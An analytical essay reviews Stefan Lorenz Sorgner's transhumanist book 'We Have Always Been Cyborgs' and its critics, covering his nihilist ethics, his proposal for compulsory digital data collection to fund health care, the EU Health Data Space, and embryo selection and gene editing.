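# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's "We Have Always Been Cyborgs": its arguments on digital data, gene technologies and human upgrading, and its critics

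## The claim that humans have always been cyborgs, and the ethics built on it

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (born 1973) is a German philosopher who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome and founded and edits the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. He is a transhumanist, meaning he thinks people should be free to use technology to extend human capacities and healthy life. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2021), he tries to give that position a philosophical basis. Bristol University Press published the book on 4 November 2021 with a 2022 imprint date, so scholars cite it under both years, and issued it again in April 2023. Its five chapters are an introduction to transhumanism, a chapter on digital minds and data ("On a Silicon-Based Transhumanism"), one on gene technologies ("On a Carbon-Based Transhumanism"), a long chapter of moral philosophy ("A Fictive Ethics") and a three-page epilogue.

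Most reviewers liked the book. Talovic (2021), in a review titled *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, called it a "refined scholarly upgrade to philosophical transhumanism", but warned that some passages could damage Sorgner if readers took them out of context. Stamati (2023), in a review also titled *We have always been cyborgs*, found it "refreshingly free of stereotypes". Sorgner's own university, John Cabot University, held a symposium on the book with seven speakers (*JCU Hosts International Symposium on Professor Sorgner's Latest Book*). The most searching discussion appeared in 2023 in the journal *Etica & Politica*, which published articles by five critics. Russell Blackford, in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, asked where the limits of freedom lie. Steven Umbrello's *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion* (2023) was about the oppressive uses of technical systems. Steve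 Fuller, in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, thought the book too timid about digital minds, and Maurizio Balistreri wanted to redesign humans for life in space. John Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, challenged the book's philosophical foundations. Sorgner answered all five in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*. A 195-page volume of Latin American replies followed in May 2025, according to the university's *Prof. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's Philosophy of Transhumanism Through a Latin American Lens* (2025).

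### From helmsman to steered organism

Sorgner means his title literally. The argument for it is short, and Stamati quotes the main steps from pages 9 and 13 of the book:

1. "Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism", and "cyber" comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, a helmsman or pilot. A cyborg is therefore "a governed, a steered organism".
2. Human reason is a tool that helps us survive. It did not arise to produce truth for its own sake.
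3. Reason does not work untrained. People need education before they can use it.
4. Educators therefore direct the human organism.
5. So humans have been cyborgs ever since they became *Homo sapiens*.

Sorgner calls any acquired improvement in capacity an upgrade, including what education adds. Language is everyone's first upgrade after birth, and mathematics and history come later by the same process of "cyborgization". *Transhumanism gets an upgrade* (Beranek, 2022) lists vaccination as another example and a brain implant such as Elon Musk's Neuralink as the next step.

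Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, in an article about space travel. They proposed adapting the astronaut's body to space, rather than carrying an earthlike environment along, by attaching devices that would regulate bodily functions automatically. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that released chemicals at a steady rate. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, broadened the term in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985). Her cyborg is a hybrid of machine and organism, and also a political symbol for people who reject sharp lines between human and animal or between organism and machine. Haraway too wrote that we are cyborgs, but she was describing the late twentieth century, whereas Sorgner applies the term to humans of every period and does not require a machine.

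The etymology does not quite support Sorgner's use of it, because a *kybernetes* is the person at the helm, and the ship is what gets steered. Stamati points out that a pilot is in control, and reads the book as treating cyborgs as both controlling and controlled. The two published versions of Beranek's review differ on this point. The 2022 text describes humans as "steered" organisms going through a series of upgrades, while the magazine version, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, describes us as "steering ourselves" through them. The difference matters because Sorgner's ethics of freedom requires adults who direct themselves, and a steered organism is more like a child directed by teachers.

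Sorgner could drop the appeal to the Greek and stipulate that "cyborg" means a steered organism. His thesis would then be trivially true, and it would be true of sheepdogs too. He might accept that, since he thinks humans differ from other animals only by degree, but we would learn little about humans in particular from the title. Using one word for both learning French and carrying a chip under the skin also obscures a difference between them. People worry about the chip because some company made it and may be able to update it, read it or switch it off, which nobody can do to a person's French. Beranek reports that Sorgner does concede one difference, which is that the new technologies vastly increase our capacity to guide our own evolution.

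In an interview with Q Magazine, Sorgner said that digital, cyborg and gene technologies continue what humans have always done, and that we therefore "have good reasons for employing them", since doing so has always made good lives more likely. This reasoning is familiar among transhumanists. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes it as a stock argument that modern human-machine hybrids merely continue a long history of tool use.

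The problem with Sorgner's claim is the word "always". Surgeons in the 1940s offered lobotomy as an improvement, and it ruined many of the people who underwent it. If an upgrade is by definition an improvement, lobotomy was never an upgrade, and the good record of past upgrades follows from the definition. That record also cannot show a prospective patient whether a new implant is an upgrade. The continuity argument is more useful against people who object to technology in the body merely because it is artificial, since Sorgner can fairly ask them what they make of literacy and the smallpox vaccine. But he needs an ethics to sort permissible upgrades from impermissible ones.

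### An ethics without fixed truths

Sorgner starts from naturalism, the view that the natural world is all there is, and adds that everything in it continually changes. He concludes, in a passage from page 18 that Danaher quotes, that the world contains nothing stable for a judgement to correspond to. Instead, we have "contingent nodal points", interpretations that help us survive and that may be wrong. He calls this position alethic nihilism, from the Greek word for truth. He later stated it more carefully, saying that no fundamental philosophical judgement has been shown to match the world, so each remains an interpretation that may be false.

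Sorgner's parallel view about values is ethical nihilism. He thinks that no substantive account of the good life holds for everyone, because people's bodies and minds require such different things, but he does not think that nothing matters. He writes on page 166, as quoted by Beranek, that someone lives well by following "their very own idiosyncratic psychophysiological demands", and he adds that these demands are harder to identify than people believe. His view therefore allows for a radical plurality of good lives. In his reply to Balistreri, Sorgner says that even deafness might be an advantage in a certain cultural setting.

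If no one can say what is good for everyone, the state and other people have little right to enforce it. The book's central norm is therefore negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others. Sorgner also states its limit: "A person's freedom ends where the freedom of another person begins" (page 137, again from Beranek). Negative freedom, for him, includes the freedom to alter one's own body and wide freedoms for parents. He bases the parents' freedoms on a comparison of genetic change with education.

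Beranek describes an example from the book that best shows how far the norm reaches. An adult brother and sister both consent to a sexual relationship. Sorgner's ethics gives no grounds for condemning them, because neither is harming anyone. It does give grounds for condemning a paedophile, who also follows an idiosyncratic drive but harms another person in doing so. Beranek points out that anthropologists have found a taboo on incest, of varying scope, everywhere. For Sorgner, this has no moral weight on its own, and imposing the taboo on the siblings would be paternalistic, even violent. His position is at least consistent. A reader who objects to the siblings' relationship has to name someone who is harmed or give up the principle that only harm to others justifies interference.

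Blackford asks who decides what counts as harm. He draws on Isaiah Berlin, who made the term "negative liberty" famous but held that the concept does not tell us how much of it we should have. Berlin thought that where to draw the frontier between private life and public authority was "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". Sorgner leaves a great deal to private choice. He objects to anyone calling people insane for wanting to die, to have a healthy leg removed, to eat parts of their own bodies or to refuse a cure for manic depression. Blackford thinks it is at least open to question whether such people are competent to decide, and that losing a healthy leg may simply be a harm.

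Sorgner's answer to Blackford is mostly about the word "violence", which he uses broadly and distinguishes from "harm". His only comments on harm are that the notion depends on one's culture and needs interpretation case by case. This weakens his position more than he seems to notice. If culture determines what harm is, then people in a culture that regards sibling incest as a harm to the family can answer him on that ground, and he cannot rebut them by citing negative freedom.

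"Norms and values are just as much fictions as money," Sorgner writes on page 41. Talovic cites pages 47 and 48 for the name of the resulting position, an ethics of "fictitious autonomy"; Sorgner writes "fictive autonomy" in his reply. Respecting people as autonomous means treating them as free to live by their own wishes, while admitting that humans invented this norm, like every other. The comparison with money is a good one, because an invention can have real effects as long as enough people accept it. It also shows that the norm is vulnerable, since it depends on that acceptance. Sorgner calls his preference for freedom an individual judgement that is "today widely shared", and Blackford wonders how widely, given the long fight over abortion in the United States and the public shaming campaigns of recent years.

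Sorgner calls his outlook "positive pessimism". The pessimism comes from Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that human desire never finds lasting satisfaction. Sorgner illustrates it with the time we spend in traffic jams, waiting rooms and meetings, and writes that "the moments of pleasure are rare" (p. 12). The positive part is that technology has reduced extreme poverty and lengthened lives, and can continue to reduce suffering. He does not expect it to end suffering, so he looks for solutions that are "as good as it gets", meaning the best of the imperfect options. His main example is a European institution that would collect everyone's digital data, though he says he is "terribly scared" of how it could be abused.

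Stamati notes that some readers might see techno-solutionism here, the habit of expecting a technical fix for every problem. Sorgner admits that technologies transhumanists admire contribute to climate change, but he still looks to technology for the remedy. His reply to his critics rather supports the suspicion. In it he rejects the proposal that people accept a lower quality of life for the sake of the environment, because he thinks beings capable of intense suffering come first. Having ruled out consuming less, he has few options besides new technology. His argument is also weaker than it appears, because a damaged climate makes humans and chimpanzees suffer too.

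Much of this philosophy comes from Friedrich Nietzsche. Sorgner takes from him the idea that all knowledge is perspectival, the naturalistic view of humans as one kind of animal among others, and the will to power, a drive to self-mastery that Sorgner sees in education and technology. He also borrows the eternal recurrence, the idea that everything will happen again and again, as a possible source of meaning, because one moment worth reliving for ever can make up for the suffering around it. Unlike Nietzsche, who wanted to overcome ethical nihilism, Sorgner is content to live with it. According to Beranek, he also calls it immoral to divide society into masters and slaves, as Nietzsche imagined.

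Rebecca Bamford, a Nietzsche scholar who spoke at the John Cabot University symposium, objected that Nietzsche's ethics and politics are too entangled for anyone to keep one and discard the other. She may well be right about Nietzsche, but Sorgner is not writing as his disciple, and someone who regards all norms as inventions is free to reject some of them. The difficulty is that nothing in Nietzsche explains why the liberal part should be the one to keep. That preference places Sorgner, as Blackford says, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill and Benjamin Constant.

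### Danaher's defence of objectivism, optimism and utopianism

Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway and a transhumanist in the English-speaking, analytic tradition, agrees with Sorgner that immortality is a fantasy and that longer healthy life is a sensible aim. But he rejects Sorgner's nihilism, pessimism and anti-utopianism. Without trying to prove the opposite views true, he argues that transhumanism is compelling only when combined with them, and that Sorgner already relies on them without acknowledging it.

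Danaher first objects to Sorgner's alethic nihilism, which is supposed to follow from the fact that the world is in continual becoming. That looks like a claim about the world. It can support the nihilism only if it is true, but then at least one judgement corresponds to reality and the nihilism is false. Danaher adds that change by itself does not rule out truth. For example, it was true yesterday that he was wearing a blue jumper, and today it is false.

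Sorgner replies that perspectivism, his theory of knowledge, applies only to fundamental philosophical judgements. He holds that empirical statements can be true or false, that scientific findings are reliable enough for him to board aeroplanes without fear, and that one and one make two by definition. He also denies that perspectivism refutes itself. He accepts that it is an interpretation and so could be false, but argues that this does not make it false.

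The exemption answers the case of the jumper but doesn't cover continual becoming, because a claim about what the world fundamentally is falls on the philosophical side of Sorgner's line. By his own account that claim may be false, so he has no exempt truth on which to rest his nihilism. He is right that "Every philosophical judgement can be false, including this one" involves no paradox, but it is a very weak claim. Philosophers call it fallibilism, and many objectivists accept it. They believe that there are moral or metaphysical truths and that they themselves may have got them wrong. On page 18 Sorgner went further and inferred that a judgement has no facts to correspond to. That stronger claim does amount to nihilism, but Danaher's dilemma defeats it. The weaker claim survives the dilemma but is compatible with objectivism.

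Sorgner also argues that in 2,500 years no philosopher has presented a philosophical judgement that truly corresponds to the world. This cannot be right as it stands, because some philosophers have asserted that God exists and others that God does not, and on ordinary logic some of them were correct. The history of philosophy supports only the weaker claim that nobody has settled such questions.

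Danaher finds it compelling that a longer healthy life would be good, since life offers pleasure and meaning. But he also asks why anyone should become a transhumanist, or write a book to persuade others, if that claim is no truer than its opposite. Sorgner answers that he is taking part in "a war over values". He argues that many people still act on inherited norms whose justification has collapsed, and that once they see this they can change how they live. He adds that claims to objective truth are dangerous, because the enemies of open societies use them to justify paternalism and violence.

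Sorgner wins part of this argument. People who want more healthy years have a reason to pursue them whether or not that wish corresponds to a moral fact, and Sorgner can appeal to wishes his readers already have. He has much less to offer against someone who does not share them. He can tell a contented authoritarian that many people now dislike being ruled, but the authoritarian already knows that. His charge that belief in objective moral truths is dangerous does not help either, because one can hold that belief and count toleration among those truths, roughly as Danaher does.

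The two disagree about optimism on a matter of fact. Danaher argues, as in *Techno-Optimism*, that a techno-optimist should believe technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad, and that adding a few pleasures to a miserable existence is not enough. He thinks the good mostly prevails. Surveys around the world find most people happy and satisfied with their lives, and people who suffer grave illness often recover a sense of meaning. He notes that people in poorer regions, especially sub-Saharan Africa, report less satisfaction, but the averages are higher than most people assume and are rising in most countries. He thinks each person is the best authority on how their own life is going.

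Sorgner suggests that this general satisfaction may be a myth among a few intellectuals. He says there are about 450 million Buddhists, 2.5 billion Christians and 1.2 billion Hindus, and that their religions teach that life is suffering, or that each of us has a cross to bear. These figures don't measure how satisfied the members are. Most people inherit their religion, and a Buddhist can affirm that life is suffering and still tell an interviewer that her own life is going well. A count of believers is therefore very weak evidence against a survey that asked people directly.

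Sorgner could have given a better reply. People asked how satisfied they are tend to judge their lives as a whole, while his page about traffic jams concerns how the hours feel as they pass. The two can differ, and Danaher's surveys do not settle how the hours feel. But this reply would also have caused Sorgner a problem, because he insists that nobody may overrule a person who says that losing a healthy leg is good for her. It would be odd to accept her judgment about the leg and then correct her when she says that she is happy.

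Sorgner and Danaher disagree about utopia largely because they define the word differently. Sorgner accepts utopias as rhetorical devices, but he argues on page 165 that taking them literally licenses totalitarian means and sacrifices living people to a future that never comes. Danaher borrows the philosopher Christopher Yorke's distinction between blueprint and horizonal utopians. Blueprint utopians, such as Plato and Thomas More, specify the ideal society in detail, and Danaher would not want to live in any of their cities. Horizonal utopians, among them Oscar Wilde and H. G. Wells, have no final design and keep moving towards better possibilities. Danaher counts Sorgner as a horizonal utopian because a society of that sort needs pluralism and "experiments in living", which Sorgner praises throughout the book. Sorgner replies that he would not call a set of guiding ideals a utopia. For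 him the word means a worldwide arrangement that makes everyone happy and thereby justifies any means of reaching it.

When utopianism is defined partly by its means, nobody in this exchange is a utopian. But Sorgner might also have asked Danaher about the people who lose from "creative destruction", which Danaher's open society requires along with continual technological progress. Those people are alive now, and because the horizon always recedes, they can be asked to make sacrifices indefinitely.

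## Collecting everyone's digital data to pay for health care

Sorgner's chief example of a solution that is "as good as it gets" is a European public body that would collect everyone's personal data and use it to help fund health insurance. He argues for it on pages 30 to 55 of the book. Most of the reasoning already appears in Delfin's *The Future of Digital Surveillance and Healthcare*, an interview he gave in April 2020. He has held to the idea since, and in *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter* (2026) he calls it a "data social contract".

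### From healthy years to total surveillance

Sorgner's argument starts from healthspan, the number of years a person lives in good health. As an ethical nihilist, he cannot call a longer healthspan good for everyone, so he claims only that most people associate it with a better life. In 2026 he cited research in which as many as 80 per cent of respondents wanted to live past 120 if they were still healthy. This is good evidence that people want healthy years, but it does not show what they would give up for them.

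Sorgner also wants medicine to treat ageing as a disease. He told Delfin that ageing-related processes cause two thirds of all deaths, and Beranek quotes him calling ageing "the worst mass murderer in the world". He wants to fight it with predictive maintenance, a term he takes from industry. Sensors in an aircraft engine can warn engineers that a part is likely to fail within six months, so that they can replace it in time. Sorgner wants sensors on and in the body, including implanted chips, to give similar warnings by tracking blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure. He mentions a sensor from Tufts University that sits on a tooth and tracks what the wearer eats.

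Doctors often cannot replace a suspect part as safely as engineers can, and some of the abnormalities they find would never have done any harm. When South Korean clinics began screening widely for thyroid cancer, diagnoses rose about fifteenfold in under twenty years, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Many of those patients had their thyroid glands removed unnecessarily. Continuous monitoring of a whole population would produce far more warnings than that screening did, and its value would depend on how many of them doctors could usefully act on.

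To learn which warnings matter, researchers need data that link people's genes, habits and illnesses, and Sorgner thinks they need them from everybody. He told Il Sole 24 Ore in *The alternative to the US and China on AI?* that the pool of data becomes "fragmented and distorted" if people can decline. Relying on volunteers does make the data less representative. The half-million participants in UK Biobank, a research database that links these kinds of data, are healthier on average than the British population. But scientists have still drawn thousands of findings from it, so his claim that a voluntary pool is "useless" for crucial insights is too strong.

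Sorgner's last premise is that the Chinese state will gain economic and political power from the data it collects, while Europe restricts its own collection through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He expects that Europe will then have to buy data from China, and on pages 37 and 38 he imagines Chinese visitors still coming for the history and the food. He concludes on page 52 that "not collecting data is not a realistic option in practice". He thinks every country will end up with what he calls an internet panopticon, in which all our digital traces "could be connected with each other" and watched permanently. In his view, Europeans can only choose who runs theirs, and he prefers an accountable European institution to American companies or an autocratic state.

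Some of his own evidence counts against his argument. In the Il Sole 24 Ore interview, he says that the average citizen has better survival rates in the EU than in the United States, thanks to universal health care. Europe achieved this with the privacy laws he wants to abandon in place. In *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies argues that Europe's regulated system for sharing health data could even make it a world leader in the field.

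### What the data would pay for

Sorgner argues that a state could take everyone's data as payment for health insurance, though doing so would seem to be expropriation. Universal health insurance is expensive, he says, and nearly everyone wants it. If the data "at least partially" covered its cost, taking them would be "the payment for a service which is widely requested" (pp. 43–44, quoted at length in *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*).

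An illustrative calculation, which is not Sorgner's, suggests that revenue from data would cover only a small part of health spending. Meta's filings for 2023 show revenue of about $75, or €70, for each European user of Facebook, nearly all of it from advertising. Eurostat's figure for health spending in the EU that year is roughly €3,800 per person. A public body that captured all of Facebook's revenue would therefore cover a little under 2 per cent of health spending, and the revenue of five platforms that size would cover about 9 per cent. These figures overstate what the scheme could raise, because revenue is not profit and because advertisers pay largely for space on someone's screen, which a health authority would not have. Medical data might sell for more than browsing data, but they would have to be worth many times as much to make a real difference to insurance contributions.

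Sorgner told Delfin about a more promising way to pay for health care with data. Drug companies need data to develop medicines, and a patent then lets them charge what they like for twenty years. A government that held the whole population's data could supply it to them in depersonalised form, under contracts that limit the price of any resulting drug. The saving could be much larger than the income from selling data. But it would depend on the companies having no other source, and by Sorgner's own account China and the American platforms would have plenty of data to offer them.

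The word "payment" is also misleading, because people can usually decline a service and not pay for it, whereas Sorgner wants participation to be compulsory. He describes a tax in kind, and the idea appears as a "public levy" in the Il Sole 24 Ore interview. That makes it easier to defend against the charge of expropriation, since few people think that all taxation is theft. Blackford points out that even John Stuart Mill thought the state could compel people to give evidence in court and to share in the common defence. But a data office would learn about a person's marriage or drinking, which a tax office doesn't learn by taking €70 from her.

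Governments could also raise money by taxing those who already profit from data. Barbara Prainsack, a professor at the University of Vienna, proposes this in ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025). Companies that profit from analysing health data on a large scale would pay licence fees or levies into a fund for public health. She shares Sorgner's view that the public should benefit from its data, but her proposal requires no new surveillance. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) objects to any trade of data for benefits, arguing that personal data are "rights-laden emanations of the person" and not commodities. Sorgner could reply that this view is a human invention, like all norms, but the same is true of the idea that data are property citizens hand over in return for insurance.

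### Privacy and the fear of sanctions

Sorgner considers two reasons why people might value privacy. The first is that information about us is our intellectual property, a concern his payment argument is meant to address. The second, which he finds more important, is that we fear sanctions. His examples on page 40 are taking strong drugs, supporting euthanasia and living polyamorously, all of which other people may punish or condemn. He told Delfin that we seem to cherish privacy but really cherish freedom. On this view, we would have little to hide if nobody suffered for harmless behaviour.

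Sorgner's safeguards follow from that diagnosis. He wants algorithms to do the monitoring, with humans seeing the data only in emergencies and other exceptional cases. The law should punish only those who directly harm others, so that negative freedom protects everyone else. He also wants citizens to be able to see how officials make decisions about their data. He stresses in the book that his conclusion makes him unhappy, and in his reply to his critics he adds that he is extremely hesitant to share his own data as things stand.

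Beranek expects this part of the book to shock new readers, but she finds the point about sanctions "fairly convincing". She notes that social media are full of evidence that we care less about privacy than we like to think. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people choose what they post, and someone who publishes her holiday photographs may not be willing to publish her blood tests.

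Blackford agrees that privacy has more to do with sanctions than with property, but he doubts that tolerance could replace privacy. He draws on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who lists facts that can lead others to shun a person who has done nothing wrong, such as a suicide attempt, a mental disorder, unemployment or illiteracy. Blackford also retells a story from the novelist Milan Kundera. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the secret police bugged conversations between two dissident writers, Jan Procházka and Václav Černý, and later broadcast them. On the tapes, Procházka gossiped, swore and made silly jokes, as people do with friends. None of this was a crime, but the broadcasts ruined his reputation at first, and the public only later turned its anger on the police.

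Sorgner can fit this into his theory, since a ruined reputation is a kind of sanction. But his remedy would not prevent it, because repealing laws against drugs or incest does not stop people thinking less of a man once they have heard him mock his colleagues. Blackford adds that surveillance is spreading quickly while tolerance spreads slowly, if at all, so the panopticon would probably arrive before the tolerance did. Sorgner replies that he takes privacy seriously, and lists his fears of abuse by technology companies, corrupt officials and authoritarian politicians. He does not answer Blackford's question of whether people lose anything when a well-run system watches them.

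The two are closer on algorithms. Blackford accepts that it makes no sense to feel ashamed in front of a program, and he thinks this is partly why people put up with Google. Talovic likewise presents the algorithms as a way of keeping the data out of reach of those who would abuse them. Sorgner goes further. He cites a 2019 study in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and infers that they would also be less afraid of being watched by one. As Blackford says, this doesn't follow, because we may trust a program's accuracy and still dread what it can work out about us. Somebody also has to decide what the algorithms look for. Voters who had agreed to medical research might later ask the police to search the same data for murderers, and then for people with suspicious friends.

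Blackford also imagines a woman with a strong and lasting desire not to carry a chip that reports on her. Sorgner defends people who want a healthy leg removed, so he ought to defend her too. On page 43 he compares compulsory chips to compulsory vaccination, which he thinks the state may impose if "the risks associated with the procedure are minimal" and the social benefits significant. He then says that chips meet this test, although elsewhere he calls the dangers to a liberal system enormous. He can reconcile the two statements by counting only the medical risk of inserting the chip, but then his test leaves out the danger that worries him most. The comparison is also flawed because an unvaccinated person may infect her neighbours, whereas a woman who withholds her data only leaves a database incomplete. The two cases are more alike during an epidemic, when her data might show whom she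 has exposed. In ordinary times it is hard to say whom she harms, and Sorgner permits interference only with those who harm others.

Talovic lists the pages on chips and total surveillance among those that could backfire on Sorgner if people quoted them out of context. The context does not make them much milder, since Sorgner argues there that everyone must take part.

### Building a system that others will inherit

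Umbrello thinks Sorgner treats technologies as neutral tools that people can use well or badly. He counters with the "design turn" in applied ethics, whose adherents hold that designers build values into technical systems, which then make some choices easier and others harder. Societies also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can know the full effects of a technology until it is in use, and by then it may be very hard to remove.

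His opening example is from Colorado, where the utility Xcel Energy locked customers out of their smart thermostats during a heatwave in 2022, citing an energy emergency, and left them unable to cool their homes. The company could not have done this to people with manual thermostats. The affected customers had all joined its rewards programme, so this was hardly tyranny. They could also leave the programme afterwards, an option nobody would have under Sorgner's scheme.

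Umbrello also cites documents from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up in 2018 and which was led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained the documents through freedom of information requests. One described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. A presentation on China listed features of American life that slow the adoption of AI, including credit cards, cash and private car ownership. Umbrello reads it as a plea for the United States to remove them, and he thinks Sorgner similarly argues that we must do something because China does it. But the presentation was a briefing on a rival's strengths, not a policy, and the documents also called the consequences of China's use of AI "draconian". They do show that officials in a democracy can want citizens'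 data for national security, a very different purpose from health insurance.

Sorgner denies that he sees technology as neutral. He accepts that a system for collecting personal data makes authoritarian abuse more likely, and insists only that abuse is not inevitable. He thus concedes most of what Umbrello wanted. He then defends copying China by comparing this to the adoption of the smallpox vaccine. The vaccine worked, other countries adopted it, and together they eradicated smallpox.

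Countries copied the vaccine because they could see that it prevented smallpox. Sorgner has shown that China collects a great deal of data, but not that the Chinese live longer in good health because of it. Governments also stopped routine vaccination once smallpox was gone, whereas data collection has no such end point. Above all, a later government can use collected data against the people it describes, which it could not do with a vaccination. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials recorded every resident's religion in the population register for ordinary administrative reasons, and after 1940 the German occupiers used the register to find Jews. Rules restricting human access would not have prevented this, because the occupiers could have changed them.

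Fuller objects that the administration this plan would need is "incredibly utopian", and that Sorgner gives no clue how anyone would run it. He notes that Sorgner also wants a European digital firewall (pages 58 and 59), and describes the goal as a "welfare superstate" with tailored health care for all, an aim he finds modest by transhumanist standards. He suggests studying two precedents. In the socialist calculation debate of the 1920s, economists argued over whether planners could ever gather the information that market prices convey. Project Cybersyn was a 1970s attempt to manage Chile's state industries through a computer network, and it ended with the military coup of 1973.

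Sorgner calls the charge absurd, since China has already built something comparable. To show that cultures can change fast, he points to Germany's move from dictatorship to democracy and to the few decades between the decriminalisation of homosexuality and same-sex marriage. His answer on China is weaker than it sounds, because the country's social credit system is largely a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes that record such things as unpaid debts, not a national medical database. *The Global Age of Algorithm* argues that the system is one case of a worldwide urge to monitor and rate people, rather than something peculiar to China. The German example also works against him, because Germany went from democracy to dictatorship within months in 1933, and a government of that kind would have Sorgner's database ready to use.

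### The European Health Data Space

The EU has meanwhile chosen a milder system, the European Health Data Space, established by *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025). According to the European Parliament's summary, *European Health Data Space*, the regulation gives people more access to and control over their own electronic health records, and opens health data to others for purposes such as research, policy-making and official statistics. Officials are still working out the details of how people will access and control their records. Macdonald's *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (2026) reports identity checks from 2027 for patients and doctors who exchange records across borders. In November 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única*, the European Commission took a further step towards letting citizens download their records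 free of charge in a standard format.

Only the second part resembles Sorgner's plan. From 2029, holders of health data will have to make them available through public bodies, which will control access. SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's shared services agency, says in a leaflet that citizens' data may serve research "with their consent", but it describes an opt-out system, in which researchers may use the data of anyone who has not objected. Researchers need authorisation and may use the data only for the purposes named in the regulation.

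The EU system still differs greatly from Sorgner's proposal. It covers health data rather than every digital trace, and nobody has to wear or carry a sensor. The European Patients' Forum, analysing the 2022 proposal for the law, describes a decentralised network in which researchers work with anonymised or pseudonymised data, so a future government would not inherit one central file on everybody. The system will not pay for anyone's insurance. The regulation ties access fees to the cost of providing access, and it forbids companies to use the data for advertising or to raise a person's premiums. Prainsack criticises the EU for saying so little about how the public will share in commercial profits, and Sorgner has a fair complaint on this point too.

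Sorgner's own evidence supports the EU's opt-out rather than compulsion. He told Delfin that voluntary schemes fail, citing organ donation. Most Germans approve of it but never register as donors, whereas in Austria, where everyone is a donor unless they object, hardly anyone objects. If Europeans object to sharing their health records as rarely, researchers will have nearly complete data without forcing anybody. But more people may object, as in England in the summer of 2021, when more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data after the health service announced a plan to pool family doctors' records.

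## Parents who choose or change their children's genes

Sorgner (2014), in *Is there a "Moral Obligation to Create Children with the Best Chance…"?*, uses the example of a couple with three genetically tested embryos from in vitro fertilisation to argue that nobody can say which is best. Embryo A would have above-average intelligence and an excellent memory, and would probably be homosexual. B would be strong, exceptionally healthy and of average height. C would be exceptionally intelligent, long-lived and extremely aggressive. The couple may select one of them. One day they may be able to modify one instead, for example by making C less aggressive.

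Real tests reveal much less. In 2025 American companies were selling parents genetic scores for their embryos, mostly for the risk of common diseases but sometimes for height and intelligence. Such scores add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Geneticists estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about two and a half IQ points on average, though some companies now claim more. Tests for single-gene diseases such as Huntington's are far more reliable.

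Doctors have used gene editing to treat patients, but hardly any embryos have been edited. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia corrected one letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal metabolic disorder. Editing an embryo could change every cell, including those that later become eggs or sperm, so a mistake might pass to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after producing the first edited babies in 2018, and in May 2025 several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

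Selecting and modifying also differ morally. If the couple implants B, A and C never become people who could complain, and B cannot complain either, because B would otherwise not have existed. If they edit C and the edit goes wrong, they have injured someone who might otherwise have been fine. Sorgner likens selecting an embryo to choosing a partner to have children with, and modifying one to educating a child. In a passage on page 19 that Blackford quotes, he counts selection as part of reproductive freedom and modification as part of educational freedom. Neither freedom includes harming another person, so his ethics easily permits selection but should permit editing only when it is reasonably safe.

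Some people would object on behalf of the embryos the couple does not use. According to Beranek, Sorgner thinks that a fertilised egg's special status is metaphysically unclear, and that the parents rather than the state should therefore decide the matter. A more cautious person could draw the opposite conclusion, because uncertainty about whether something has a right to life is usually a reason to leave it alone.

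### Gene editing as a kind of education

Sorgner's central argument about modification (pages 83 to 99 of the book) is that parents who enhance a child's genes are doing something structurally analogous to educating the child, so the two practices deserve the same kind of moral evaluation. Sorgner (2015) gives an earlier version in *The Future of Education*. By education he means parents passing on culture, guided by some idea of what is good. Parents who enhance a child's genes also act on such an idea. In both cases they decide for a child who cannot yet decide, and they usually love the child and can draw on experience. Since we approve of education, he argues, we cannot condemn genetic enhancement as such.

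In *Nussbaum's Capability Approach and the Structural Analogy of Educational and Genetic Enhancement*, Sorgner (2018) says the analogy does not imply that every genetic enhancement is good, just as not all education is good. The couple would still have to ask whether a particular edit was wise.

His argument also depends on what happens if parents do nothing. Without enhancement, he says, a child faces "genetic roulette", and without education it faces the life of Kaspar Hauser, the German foundling who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. These alternatives are hardly comparable, because a child whom nobody educates is severely harmed, whereas almost everyone who has ever lived had unedited genes. In the 2018 article, Sorgner responds to the objection that education is necessary and editing is not. He cites epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence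 unchanged, and takes it to suggest that upbringing may alter hereditary traits. He also quotes two researchers in the field who say that "hard evidence is sparse". Even if the evidence were better, it would show that education has biological effects but wouldn't show that children need editing.

The comparison between education and gene editing is also weak because parents have less experience to guide them when editing. Parents who make a child practise the piano have seen other children do it, and they can stop if she is miserable. A couple editing C would have almost no precedents to learn from and would make the change before they had met the child.

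### Habermas and the child who cannot answer back

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejected the comparison with education in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He would allow the couple to edit an embryo to prevent a serious disease, because they can assume the child would agree, but he would tell them not to edit for talent or temperament.

One of his reasons is that genetic changes are irreversible, while a grown child can revise what she learned from her parents. Sorgner replies that education can be irreversible too. He cites Aristotle's view that a character trait formed by repetition may be impossible to lose, and psychiatric findings that only 10 to 15 per cent of patients with obsessional neuroses recover. The psychiatric findings do not help him much, since parents who traumatise a child have done something wrong. His example of a mother tongue is much better, because nobody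 thinks parents wrong a child by teaching her one, even though they impose it without asking and she may never be able to forget it.

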